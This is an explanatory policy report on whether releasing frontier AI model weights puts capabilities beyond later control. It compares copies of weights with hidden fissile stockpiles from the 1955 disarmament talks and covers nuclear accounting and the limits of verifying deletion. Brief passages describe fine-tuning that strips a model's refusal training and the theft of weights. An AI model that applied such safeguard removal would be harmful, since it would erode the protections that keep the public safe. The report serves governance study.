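# Does publishing frontier AI model weights put a capability beyond later control?

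## What the irreversibility claim says

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model remotely. Others publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without permission. A common view in AI governance is that publication is irreversible, because afterward nobody can take the model's abilities back or hold them within agreed limits. The view matters most for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability at the time, since a mistake about a weak model does little harm. It has a precedent in arms control, where the disarmament plans of 1955 failed because no inspector could rule out hidden stocks of bomb material.

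### Weights, downloads and hosted models

A model's weights are numbers that a computer sets during training. It runs an enormous number of examples through the model and adjusts the weights a little each time, until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The result is a set of files. A short program reads them and does the arithmetic that produces an answer, a step engineers call inference. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, offers 2.8 trillion weights for download, along with two lines of code that load them. The files come to about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, or about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte, a common form of compression, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a news item on a Chinese technology site. Either version fits on one large hard drive.

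With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights. People use the model through an app or a programming interface (API), and the developer's servers run it and send back only the answer. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro this way on 24 October 2026, and the weights were still private three days later, when Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks models, ranked the model. In early November, Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face for others to deploy independently, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). For the roughly eleven days before that, Moonshot could have shut the model off for everyone.

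The company had used a more limited form of this power in July. Krywko (2026) recounts in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that it stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the earlier Kimi K3, because demand had outrun its servers. It also promised to publish the full weights by 27 July. Once other organisations could host K3 themselves, Moonshot would no longer be able to keep anybody from using it by turning away subscribers.

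The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot access to models released with weights, data and code and no restrictions on use. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever else the developer withholds. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the description of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The missing data make little difference to whether a release can be reversed, because the weights are enough to run and alter the model.

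People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted in a 2024 study of open weights that this takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. People use fine-tuning to teach a model a minority language or the conventions of legal drafting, and also to remove safeguards. Developers typically train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a small number of harmful examples can undo that training. Some developers also offer fine-tuning of models they host, and customers have occasionally broken safeguards that way, but the developer still controls the service and can close the customer's account.

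### What a developer gives up

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that the operator of a hosted model can update safety filters, revoke access, watch for patterns of misuse, or shut the system down after launch. Once the weights are published, the developer can do none of this for downloaded copies. It doesn't see the requests, so it cannot spot abuse or trace an incident to an account, and it has no accounts to ban. Filters that screen prompts and answers are separate programs, which someone running a private copy can leave out. A repair to a hosted model reaches every user at once, but a repaired version of a published model reaches only the people who download it.

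Once the weights are published, the only safeguards that remain are those trained into them, and these last only as long as they withstand fine-tuning. Developers can make these safeguards more likely to last by removing hazardous material from the training data, because users cannot reactivate knowledge the model never acquired. However, users can supply the missing information in a prompt or train the model on it.

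Customers often want the developer to give up this control. Amazon (2026), announcing its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, cited customers who wanted to run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. A hospital that runs the model itself can keep patient records on its premises, and no supplier can cut off its access or change the model without warning. Because the developer cannot withdraw the weights, these customers can rely on keeping the model, but so can people the developer does not trust, which is a hazard if the model turns out to be dangerous.

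### The claim as its holders put it

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues write, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." Over a hundred experts guided the report, including nominees of more than thirty countries and international organisations. Hosting sites can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues count as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. They say irreversibility only makes harm "harder to mitigate", which leaves room for measures that work without recovering the files. NTIA was more cautious, calling widely released weights difficult to "un-release". It gave the example of the French company Mistral, which published a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could be ordered to remove it.

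A second statement comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), which describes open-weight releases as "one-directional", meaning that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The statement carries some extra weight because the framework was written for both Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer whose business includes publishing weights. Z.AI had the strongest open-weight model in the world in June, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026).

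That asymmetry leads to an argument about timing. A developer that withholds the weights can still publish them later, but cannot take them back once they are published. If evidence of danger turns up a month after release, the operator of a hosted model can act on it directly, whereas the publisher has to rely on hosting platforms, firms that build on the model, and whoever defends the likely targets. Tse and colleagues conclude that testing has to come before release and cover the worst version of the model an attacker could produce by fine-tuning, and that the threshold for treating a capability as dangerous should be lower for a download than for an API.

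The asymmetry is a reason to wait mainly when waiting will produce information, and none of this amounts to a case against publishing. The framework's analysis begins with the benefits, including outside scrutiny, cheaper research and a wider spread of power, and a developer that waits withholds them in the meantime. Z.AI itself chose to wait with its GLM-5.3 model. It gave vetted security partners early access, widened access later, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

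### Four meanings of "irreversible"

Writers on the subject use "irreversibility" to make at least four separate claims. Bengio and colleagues mean that published weights cannot be recalled. Zhang means that publication removes every control at once, including monitoring.

The narrowest version of the irreversibility claim is that nobody can recall published weights, meaning get back or destroy every copy. A different claim is that nobody can verify who holds a copy. Either claim could be true without the other. If every holder quietly deleted the weights, the recall would have succeeded, but nobody could prove it. And even a complete register of holders would not help against those who refused to delete their copies.

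A stronger claim is that nobody can limit how people who have the file use the model. The last claim, that nobody can undo the effects of that use, hardly depends on the file. If a criminal steals records with a model's help, the records stay stolen even if every copy of the model is deleted, or if it was a hosted model that its developer has since switched off. Copies may also stop mattering, even if they still exist, once defenders have repaired the weaknesses that the model could exploit.

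Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how limits on use can still work when recalling the weights is hopeless. Suppose ten thousand people have downloaded the model. Nobody will get all those copies back. But a single computer with consumer graphics cards has essentially no chance of running the model, even in compressed form, as 问舟 notes. Most of the ten thousand would have to rent servers, and if the rental companies refused to run the model, most of the copies would go unused.

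An organisation with its own data centre could avoid controls applied through companies that rent out computing power, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. NTIA said in 2024 that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal takedown requests work. When a small model runs on a laptop, there is no rental company or data centre through which the authorities can control it.

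### Release, leak and theft

Weights can also get out without the developer's consent, so "irreversible" can describe rather different situations. After a public release, anyone may have a copy and everyone knows it, but the developer has chosen the timing and usually tested the model with publication in mind. A public leak spreads copies just as widely, and the developer learns of it when everyone else does, without having had a chance to prepare a version fit for release. This happened to Meta in early 2023, when one of its language models appeared online.

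A secret theft may leave a single extra copy in the world, perhaps known only to the thief, who may keep it secret because a stolen model is worth more if rivals lack it. Recall is then at least conceivable, because there is so little to recover, but verification is hardest, because nobody knows to look. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves would target the most capable closed models and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a company. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a well-executed theft would leave nothing to document. The thief can also turn the theft into a leak at any time by posting the files, which can't be undone.

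### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337 on an index that tracks capability over time, while the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports these scores and estimates that open models are about three months behind the closed frontier. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights had been released two days earlier, was the strongest American open model, with 323. Before the Kimi and Ergo weights were public, the best downloadable models were two Chinese ones, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which tied in Artificial Analysis's October ranking.

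Chinese companies have dominated this field, though less completely than they did in the summer. In October, Lambert (2026) estimated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without two new American releases, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would outrank the best Western one.

The gap between the best open models and the closed ones also varies widely by task. In a comparison that Amazon published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on one software engineering test, DeepSWE, but less than half as high on another, FrontierSWE v2. The best open models can therefore fairly be called "frontier" for only some purposes. Their makers answer to different governments, so no single country could stop further releases by regulating its own companies.

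### From public weights to impossible limits

Getting from "the weights are public" to "limits are impossible" takes several premises, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest. The premises about counting and recall show at most that limits on possession fail, meaning rules about who may hold a model. Limits on use, meaning rules about running it, fail only if the premises about hardware and checking are true as well. In order, the argument runs:

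1. Nobody can account for the copies. A state or a company can always keep one that it has not declared, and inspectors have even less to measure than they do with uranium or plutonium.
2. Nobody can recall them. Takedown orders and licence terms reach the public hosting sites and leave private copies where they are.
3. The people who hold copies can run them, at a price and on hardware within their reach.
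4. No outsider can check or restrict what they run, even with the cooperation of chip makers and data centres.
5. The model stays powerful long enough to matter, although defences improve and newer models overtake it.
6. The capability would have stayed scarce without the release. If other developers or thieves would have spread it within months anyway, the marginal risk, which is what the release adds to the danger already there, is small.
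7. Whoever decides to publish therefore decides once, for everybody, and any effective limit has to come before that decision.

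## Hidden fissile stockpiles and the 1955 disarmament talks

The argument's first premise is that nobody can account for every copy of a published model. Governments faced a similar problem with fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear weapon. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough for one weapon. By the mid-1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union had both been making fissile material for years. Their diplomats were discussing how to abolish nuclear weapons, but neither side could check how much of the material the other already had.

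### The talks of 1955

American, Soviet, British, French and Canadian delegates negotiated behind closed doors in a subcommittee of the United Nations Disarmament Commission. The Soviet Union had long demanded an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons. In September 1954 it dropped that demand and agreed to work from an Anglo-French plan, as Clemens and Griffiths recount in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (1965). Under the Western version of that plan, the powers would cut their conventional forces in two stages and eliminate all nuclear weapons at the end.

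American officials already doubted that anyone could verify the last step, the elimination of nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955) records the argument, made at a meeting that January, that nobody could fully account for past production, so continuing to call for elimination would endanger the free nations. One suggestion was to support a reduction in the number of weapons instead. In March the American delegation warned the subcommittee that there might be no plan in sight that could guarantee complete elimination, according to a memorandum that accompanied the White House's *Statement by the President* (1956).

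On 10 May the Soviet delegation presented a new plan, which accepted the Western figures for troop levels, the Western timing for nuclear disarmament and a single inspectorate. The French delegate, Jules Moch, said it looked "too good to be true". The Soviets also conceded in the plan that there were "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for making nuclear weapons in secret. This wording refers to manufacture, not old stocks, but Clemens and Griffiths read it as an admission that a state could hide a stockpile. On 11 May the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, told his allies that it was possible to have controllers but not to exert control.

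Moscow nevertheless kept calling for complete nuclear disarmament. To get around the contradiction, it proposed settling the main Cold War disputes early and stationing inspectors at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to warn of a surprise attack. These inspectors might have detected troop movements, but they were unlikely to detect a few kilograms of plutonium stored in a vault.

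Western governments now backed away from abolition. In his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, President Eisenhower (1955) told the July summit that his government knew of no inspection method that would make the elimination of nuclear weapons certain. He proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. On 6 September his disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, placed a "reservation" on every disarmament position the United States had taken before the summit.

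Harold Macmillan, the British foreign secretary, argued against abolition at a meeting of foreign ministers in November. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings*, he called it misleading to demand total abolition while admitting that a state could evade control. A small error or deception might not matter much in a count of tanks, but with nuclear weapons it could be decisive. His French counterpart, Antoine Pinay, wanted to set aside the general plan and begin with limited measures. In December the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7 for a resolution that took a similar approach.

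Historians dispute the motives behind the proposals. Clemens and Griffiths suggest that Moscow may have made its May offer to set the mood for the summit, while Burr (2010), in *We can't go on the way we are*, finds that both sides sought propaganda and military advantage. Some delegates also doubted that the technical problem was enough to block an agreement. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 807th Meeting* (1955), the Yugoslav delegate, Mates, argued that the difficulty of detecting stockpiles was insurmountable only when combined with a lack of trust. Governments that trusted each other could have accepted some doubt about the numbers, but these governments lacked that trust, and the accounting could not remove the doubt.

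### Why the accounts never balance

Checking a stock of fissile material is much like stocktaking in a warehouse. Inspectors start with everything the state has declared that it produced. They subtract the known uses and losses, such as material that the state exploded in tests, burned in reactors or threw out as waste. The result is the amount that ought to be there. Then they measure what is actually there and take the difference, which is the material unaccounted for:

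material unaccounted for = (production − uses and losses) − measured stock

Podvig, Diakov and colleagues (2017), in *Verifiable Declarations of Fissile Material Stocks*, note that such differences are common and do not necessarily mean anything has gone missing. Every term in the sum has its own error. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, where nobody can weigh it, so operators calculate the amount from how the reactor ran. Some of it stays behind in tanks and pipes, some spills, and some leaves in sludge that nobody can sample properly.

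Clerical errors add to the uncertainty. Göttsche (2024) reports in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* that British officials found many of their early records destroyed, and that some surviving entries had no unit of mass. About two thirds of the discrepancy in American plutonium accounts arose before the late 1960s, when calculations and measuring instruments were cruder.

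The difference can also be negative, when inspectors measure more material than the records predict. The operator of the British plant at Sellafield compared its own gap, about 0.5 percent, with the gold industry, where the metal recovered never exactly matches the estimate for the ore. Acton, in *Verification issues*, quotes this defence and gives the figures, in tonnes, for the only two nuclear powers that have published accounts of their military stocks:

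| Material | Calculated stock | Measured stock | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| US plutonium | 102.3 | 99.5 | 2.8 |
| US highly enriched uranium | 623.5 | 620.3 | 3.2 |
| UK plutonium | 3.22 | 3.51 | −0.29 |
| UK highly enriched uranium | 21.64 | 21.86 | −0.22 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. At those rates, the missing American uranium would be enough for about 130 weapons and the missing plutonium for about 350. Göttsche estimates that a moderately sophisticated weapon could contain as little as 12 to 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 3 to 4 kilograms of plutonium, which would raise the totals to at least 210 and 700.

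These errors are proportionally small, about 0.5 percent of the calculated uranium and 2.7 percent of the calculated plutonium. But a one percent error in a stockpile of 100 tonnes of plutonium is a tonne, or 125 bombs at the IAEA's rate. A state with a large programme can therefore keep honest, careful records and still be unable to account for a hundred bombs' worth of material.

The United States later revised its plutonium gap from 2.8 to 2.4 tonnes, still enough for 300 weapons. According to Inside Defense, officials explained that workers had recovered material while clearing and closing plants at Rocky Flats and Hanford. The same update raised the estimate of plutonium in waste from 3.9 to 9.7 tonnes. Most of the increase came from stock that the government had since decided to discard, but about 1.4 tonnes came from waste that the first account had left out and from higher estimates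 for waste discarded decades earlier.

So a gap doesn't show whether anyone stole or hid anything, because, as Acton points out, nobody can tell diverted material from material unaccounted for.

Foreign inspectors would know less than the state's own accountants. They could not accurately check how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium the United States had used in tests and reactors or lost in waste. Acton puts this unverifiable material at more than 3.4 tonnes of plutonium and more than 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, or over 400 weapons' worth of each. A dishonest government could even make its books balance by claiming to have thrown away plutonium that it had hidden, so the published gap does not measure how much a state might be concealing.

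### Melman's attempt to reconstruct past output

Melman (1958) led *Inspection for Disarmament*, the first large public study of what inspectors could do about such problems. The study assumed that governments wanted an extensive disarmament treaty and considered whether anyone could police it. Melman was optimistic about policing future production. Devastating a large country would take an estimated 200 to 400 big missiles, and building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years, much of it in specialised plants that inspectors could watch. Weapons that a state had made and hidden before the inspectors arrived were a much harder problem.

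Inspectors could begin with military records, because armies put serial numbers on costly equipment and log each transfer. But a government could forge these records. Although tests of paper and ink might expose a forgery, Melman did not consider records a firm basis for checking a declared stock.

Two of the study's contributors, Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein, then tried to work out a factory's past output from physical evidence. They used a plant in the American Midwest that made a precision motor-driven product. They planned to observe the plant for a limited period and derive an equation linking its output to inputs that factories routinely record, such as water or electricity. Inspectors could then put old meter readings into the equation to estimate past output and compare it with what a government had declared.

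The experiment failed. The error could well have been too large for a check on weapons, partly because the plant's workers had become steadily more productive through many small changes in method, so a given amount of input no longer produced the same output. Derman and Klein also warned that if managers regularly removed a fixed share of the products without recording it, the method would have trouble detecting the removal or estimating its size.

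Melman concluded that the problem of verifying past production through materials accounting was "substantially unsolved". Early disarmament agreements might therefore control production while permitting and registering caches of arms, much as an agreement on AI could tolerate existing copies of a model. Permitting the caches would remove one motive for cheating, because a government has less reason to hide weapons it may keep, but it would not reveal a cache that somebody chose not to register.

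Melman also held inspection to a lower standard than Eisenhower had at Geneva. Eisenhower looked for a method that would make elimination certain, while Melman thought no system could guarantee perfect compliance. In his view, inspection only had to make evasion extremely difficult, because ending the arms race was worth some risk of being cheated. Macmillan would presumably have replied that the risk from a few hidden nuclear weapons was too great.

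The study's historical cases support some of that pessimism. In Palestine, British authorities searched house by house under curfew and found no more than one percent of the weapons that the Jewish underground made or smuggled in. In Germany after the First World War, the organisers of secret rearmament kept packages of weapons moving through the freight system, so Allied inspectors had no depot to raid.

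Melman proposed relying on informers. Secret production needs thousands of workers, and a single defector could expose it. Melman argued that setting up a hidden store would also take many people, though guarding a finished one presumably takes far fewer.

### What old reactors and waste reveal

Since about 1990, researchers have been developing nuclear archaeology, the forensic study of old reactors, enrichment plants and waste to find out how much fissile material was produced. It tries to do for bomb material what Derman and Klein could not do for motor-driven machines. The task is easier because a reactor changes the materials inside it predictably.

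The method with the best record uses graphite. Many of the reactors that made plutonium contain graphite blocks, which stay in place while operators replace the fuel. Neutrons from the fuel gradually turn some of the impurity atoms in the blocks into isotopes, or variants, of a different mass. Scientists can use the ratio of isotopes in a set of samples to estimate how many neutrons the graphite has absorbed, and from that how much plutonium the reactor made.

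Between 1995 and 1997, scientists tried this at Trawsfynydd, a power station in Wales. They estimated that it had produced 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, give or take 190 kilograms. Acton reports that the estimate was within 100 kilograms of the correct figure. This result was far better than the factory experiment's, but the 190-kilogram margin is still enough plutonium for about 24 bombs, from a single site.

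Acton counts 45 plutonium production reactors, of which 34 used graphite and eleven used heavy water. The heavy-water reactors have no graphite to sample, so scientists have had to look for other parts to test. If the owner has demolished the reactor, there may be nothing left to sample.

Inspectors can use reprocessing waste to detect a false declaration even when they can't determine the amount of plutonium separated. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel in a single campaign in 1990. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 builds up in it, so the plutonium from a single campaign should match the traces in the waste. The plutonium North Korea showed inspectors contained 2.4 percent plutonium-240, but the plutonium in the waste contained about 2.25 percent. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms of plutonium,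 more than it admitted, but could never fully establish how much.

South Africa is the best example of what inspectors can do when a government cooperates. After it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it gave the IAEA thousands of pages of records on its former weapons programme. Nobody knew exactly how much uranium-235 remained in the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, and this alone made the total output uncertain by 526 kilograms, enough for 21 weapons. The actual gap between the records and the stock was less than a fifth of that amount.

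In 1993 the IAEA judged the declaration consistent with the plant's history, although it could not strictly exclude hidden production. Inspectors later spent several years measuring the waste before stating that the uranium was fully accounted for. South Africa's programme was small, so a similar exercise in the United States or Russia would take far longer. Podvig and colleagues expect it could take decades and might never be complete.

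Hidden stockpiles are hard to rule out partly because production often leaves traces in a reactor or a waste tank, while most uses and losses leave nothing an outsider can examine. Scientists may be able to show that a reactor made four tonnes of plutonium, but not that its owner used up one of those tonnes. They also can't search directly for the finished weapons because, as Göttsche writes, no reliable method exists for detecting undeclared warheads. A state could usually keep one or a few warheads without anyone being able to tell.

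Large deceptions are much harder. To hide a hundred bombs' worth of plutonium, a state would have to make its records agree with the graphite, the waste and the stock that inspectors could measure. Göttsche proposes analysing all these sources together, because a forger who fools one test might be caught by another. In a simplified simulation, this kind of analysis correctly separated two plutonium campaigns twenty years apart, one of them undeclared. Göttsche expects the methods to need at least another decade of development and testing.

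### Limiting what inspectors cannot find

Together, these methods can estimate the maximum size of a hidden stockpile, but none of them can find one. Inspectors estimate the most fissile material that the known plants could have produced, then subtract the stock they have measured and the losses they have confirmed. The remainder is the most material from those plants that the state could be hiding.

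Göttsche uses North Korea as an example, with a rough estimate of 35 kilograms of plutonium and 750 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If the plutonium figure could be wrong by 10 percent and the uranium figure by 20 percent, the combined uncertainty is about seven warheads. Inspectors would not know whether North Korea had kept seven warheads or none, but other governments could plan for seven.

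The ceiling holds only if there are no secret plants. Fissile material comes from reactors and from enrichment and reprocessing plants, which are usually large enough to find, whereas anyone with a disk can copy a model's weights. The assumption has become less safe even for nuclear material. Burr notes that an American report warned as early as 1960 that plants using the new centrifuge technology to enrich uranium would be easier to conceal than older plants.

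A ceiling's usefulness depends on how many weapons the parties are allowed to keep. If two countries have several thousand warheads each, a hidden reserve of 300 makes little difference to the balance between them. If both have promised to have none, the one with the reserve has a monopoly. Göttsche warns that if the United States cut its arsenal to some hundreds of warheads, the uncertainty about its fissile material could be as large as the arsenal. The accounting problem therefore ruled out abolition but not more modest limits.

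Podvig and colleagues describe deferred verification as one way to postpone the problem. A state declares how much material is in its active weapons programme and closes that part to inspectors. No material may enter afterward, and inspectors measure everything that comes out. Once the closed part is empty, the measured total should match the declaration, so inspectors would eventually detect a false figure. The scheme is only a proposal, and it would not guarantee that inspectors find material the state has hidden elsewhere.

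A ceiling is also more useful if it stops rising, which requires the state to stop production. In September 1956 Eisenhower considered Stassen's proposal to put all future production under international inspection and reserve it for non-weapons purposes. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that the military would have to revise all its war plans. Eisenhower went ahead, and the United States took the idea to the UN in January 1957.

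The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1957) shows that by April, Stassen's first aim for a limited opening agreement was to halt the production of material for weapons. This change of aim made the inspectors' task more manageable, because they would have to watch the plants and look for secret ones but not establish what each side had produced since the 1940s.

The weakness of a production halt was that it would have preserved the American lead. Eisenhower noted that a halt would leave the United States with a "very substantial nuclear capability". The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin asked why Moscow should accept one when the Americans had been producing for five years longer. According to Burr, the Soviet Union refused until it had caught up.

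In 1992 the United States announced that it would no longer produce fissile material for weapons, and during that decade Britain, France, Russia and China announced or began to observe moratoria. They stopped without first establishing how much material each already had. A binding treaty was harder to reach. Burr wrote in 2010 that Pakistan was obstructing the negotiations because its stockpile was smaller than India's.

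## Why copies of weights are harder to account for than fissile material

Inspectors who can't find a state's hidden plutonium can still estimate the most it could be hiding, because every kilogram had to be produced in a plant at considerable cost and stored plutonium doesn't multiply. A model's weights are also expensive to produce, but anyone who has the files can make as many copies as they like.

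### How the two compare

| Property | Fissile material | Published model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first unit | Reactors or enrichment plants, and years of work | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a large model |
| Cost of the next unit | More fuel or ore, power and plant time | Space on a drive |
| Size | About half a litre for 8 kilograms of plutonium | 1.56 terabytes for Kimi K3 |
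| Physical signature | Radiation, and traces in plants and waste | Nothing to distinguish the drive from any other |
| Effect of use | Explosions and reactors consume it | None |
| Is the total conserved? | Yes, apart from uses and losses | No |
| People who must keep the secret | Thousands to produce it, far fewer to guard it | One |

The first unit of either fissile material or model weights is expensive to produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, reports that the largest models take tens of thousands of advanced chips to train. After the first unit, a state that wants another bomb's worth of plutonium still has to irradiate and reprocess more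 fuel, whereas someone who has a copy of a model needs only a spare drive to make another.

A copy of Kimi K3, the Chinese model whose weights Moonshot published in July, takes up little space. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's announcement, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format. That comes to 1.4 terabytes, the same as the compressed form of its successor, K3.1 Pro. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) noted on the day of release that the download was slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, partly because the format adds a scaling factor for every 32 weights. A 20-terabyte hard drive could hold twelve copies, and sending one over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours.

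A bomb's worth of plutonium and a copy of the weights can both fit in a cupboard, but the weights are harder to find because they have no physical signature. A detector can pick up radiation from unshielded plutonium at close range, and traces of its production remain at the plant for decades. A drive with Kimi K3 on it looks and weighs the same as a drive full of films. If the files are encrypted, an inspector who reads the drive will see only what appears to be random data.

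Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as a copy. They could look for the exact files Moonshot published by computing a short fingerprint from each file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes how users fine-tune a published model, merge it with others, compress it and upload the result, which somebody else then alters again. Each step makes the model's origin harder to trace. Inspectors could test for resemblance instead of an exact match, but they would still need access to the unencrypted files. Plutonium is easier to identify because it remains plutonium when melted or mixed with another metal.

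Melman hoped in 1958 to rely on informers, but they are also less useful for tracking weights, because one person can copy a set without telling anybody. Most holders of a published model have no secret to keep, because they downloaded a file that the developer offered them. If a government later made possession illegal, they could keep their copies by doing nothing.

Weights are simpler to account for than fissile material in one respect. Running a model doesn't use them up, so an inspector wouldn't have to check claims about past uses and losses. But the supply also never shrinks through use.

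### No upper limit on hidden copies

As long as there are no secret plants, the ceiling on hidden fissile material is roughly:

hidden material ≤ error rate × total production

No similar formula exists for copies of weights, because the number of copies doesn't depend on how many the developer made. Suppose inspectors destroy all but one copy of Kimi K3, and in each round everyone who has a copy sends it to one new person. After *n* rounds there are 2ⁿ copies, so ten rounds produce 1,024. At three and a half hours a round, that would take about a day and a half.

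An inspector searching for copies of a model has to find every one, because any that remain can be used to replace the rest. Finding 99 percent of them may therefore achieve almost nothing, whereas finding 99 percent of a state's hidden plutonium removes 99 percent of the bombs the state could make.

The chance of finding every copy falls quickly as the number of holders grows. If there are *N* holders and inspectors have the same independent chance *p* of finding each one, then:

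chance of finding all of them = *p*ᴺ

If inspectors have a probability *p* = 0.99 of finding each holder, they have a 90 percent chance of finding all of ten holders and a 37 percent chance of finding all of a hundred. With a thousand holders, the chance is about one in 23,000, and the inspectors would miss ten holders on average. For an even chance of finding all thousand, *p* would have to be about 0.9993.

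In practice, the searches for different holders wouldn't be independent. One arrest might lead the police to other holders, which would make the true chance of finding everyone higher than the formula gives. But that chance can never exceed the chance of finding the holder who is best at hiding. If inspectors were certain to find 999 hobbyists but had a 5 percent chance of finding the copy held by a foreign intelligence service, their chance of finding every copy would be 5 percent. An average detection rate of 99 percent is therefore a poor guide to whether a search would succeed, especially since the people who most want to keep a dangerous model are likely to hide it best.

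Nobody knows *N* either. A hosting site can count downloads, but one person may download a model five times, or download it once and pass it to fifty colleagues. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Willison found that OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, already offered it from seven providers. Moonshot's licence requires large companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Those agreements could give Moonshot a list of K3's biggest commercial hosts, but not of private users or companies that ignored the licence.

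Some copies of the weights are more dangerous than others, because a copy matters only if somebody can use it. A forgotten drive in a student's desk is no threat, and a student who remembers it may not be able to afford the hardware to run the model. But inspectors still have to account for that copy, because the student can give the files to someone who does have the hardware. Inspectors who don't know where the copy is can't know who will end up with it.

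### Why nobody can prove deletion

Suppose a company wants to show other countries that it has destroyed a model's weights. If inspectors watch it shred a drive, they know that the drive no longer contains the model, but they don't know whether other drives do. They could ask the company to fill a computer's entire memory with random numbers and read them back, which would show that the computer had no room left for the weights. But this wouldn't rule out copies on computers the inspectors hadn't been shown.

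Destroying fissile material reveals more about what remains than destroying copies of weights does, because the total amount of material is limited. If a state could have made at most 100 kilograms of plutonium and gives up 60, it can have at most 40 left. A company that destroys 60 copies of a model's weights could still have any number left, because it could have made any number of copies.

The company itself may not know about every copy of its weights. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that developers train a frontier model on many groups of chips at once, each of which may hold its own copy of the weights, and save many intermediate versions during training. Backups and employees' machines may contain more. An executive can therefore truthfully say only that the company has deleted every copy it knows about.

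Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, considers whether tamper-proof training records could solve the problem. The records might show where the weights were supposed to go, but an attacker can sometimes reconstruct data from a chip's physical behaviour, such as its power consumption, without leaving an entry in them. This would be much easier for a developer with the chips in its own building than for an outsider. Barnett concludes that verifiable deletion is "an unsolved problem", and that other states might be unable to confirm even a real deletion.

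According to Harack and colleagues, a state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no equally simple way to prove that it lacks one. South Africa eventually satisfied the IAEA because inspectors could measure its uranium and waste. An AI developer could be just as open and still have no physical total against which inspectors could check its account.

### When a count could still mean something

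A count is more useful if the weights have never been public and only a few known parties have them. If three companies each hold a copy, and inspectors have a 99 percent chance of confirming each one, they have a 97 percent chance of confirming all three. It is harder to know that no other copies exist. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to keep weights within a limited group, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody in the group had made another copy. The weights could also be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

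Hardware that prevents copying could make the list of holders more credible. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes devices that would physically protect a model's weights, partly so that countries could make verifiable commitments about who can access the model and how they deploy it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes a rule that would tie each copy of the most capable models to particular machines, which would have to prove their identity and block duplication.

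Engineers have built some of the pieces, but mostly at a small scale. One system Gomes cites can move protected software between machines in 0.7 seconds without letting anyone clone it, but that figure is for software with up to 16 kilobytes of data. Kimi K3 is about a hundred million times larger. Most existing protection of this kind runs on ordinary processors rather than graphics chips, which ran models about twelve times faster on average in tests Gomes reports.

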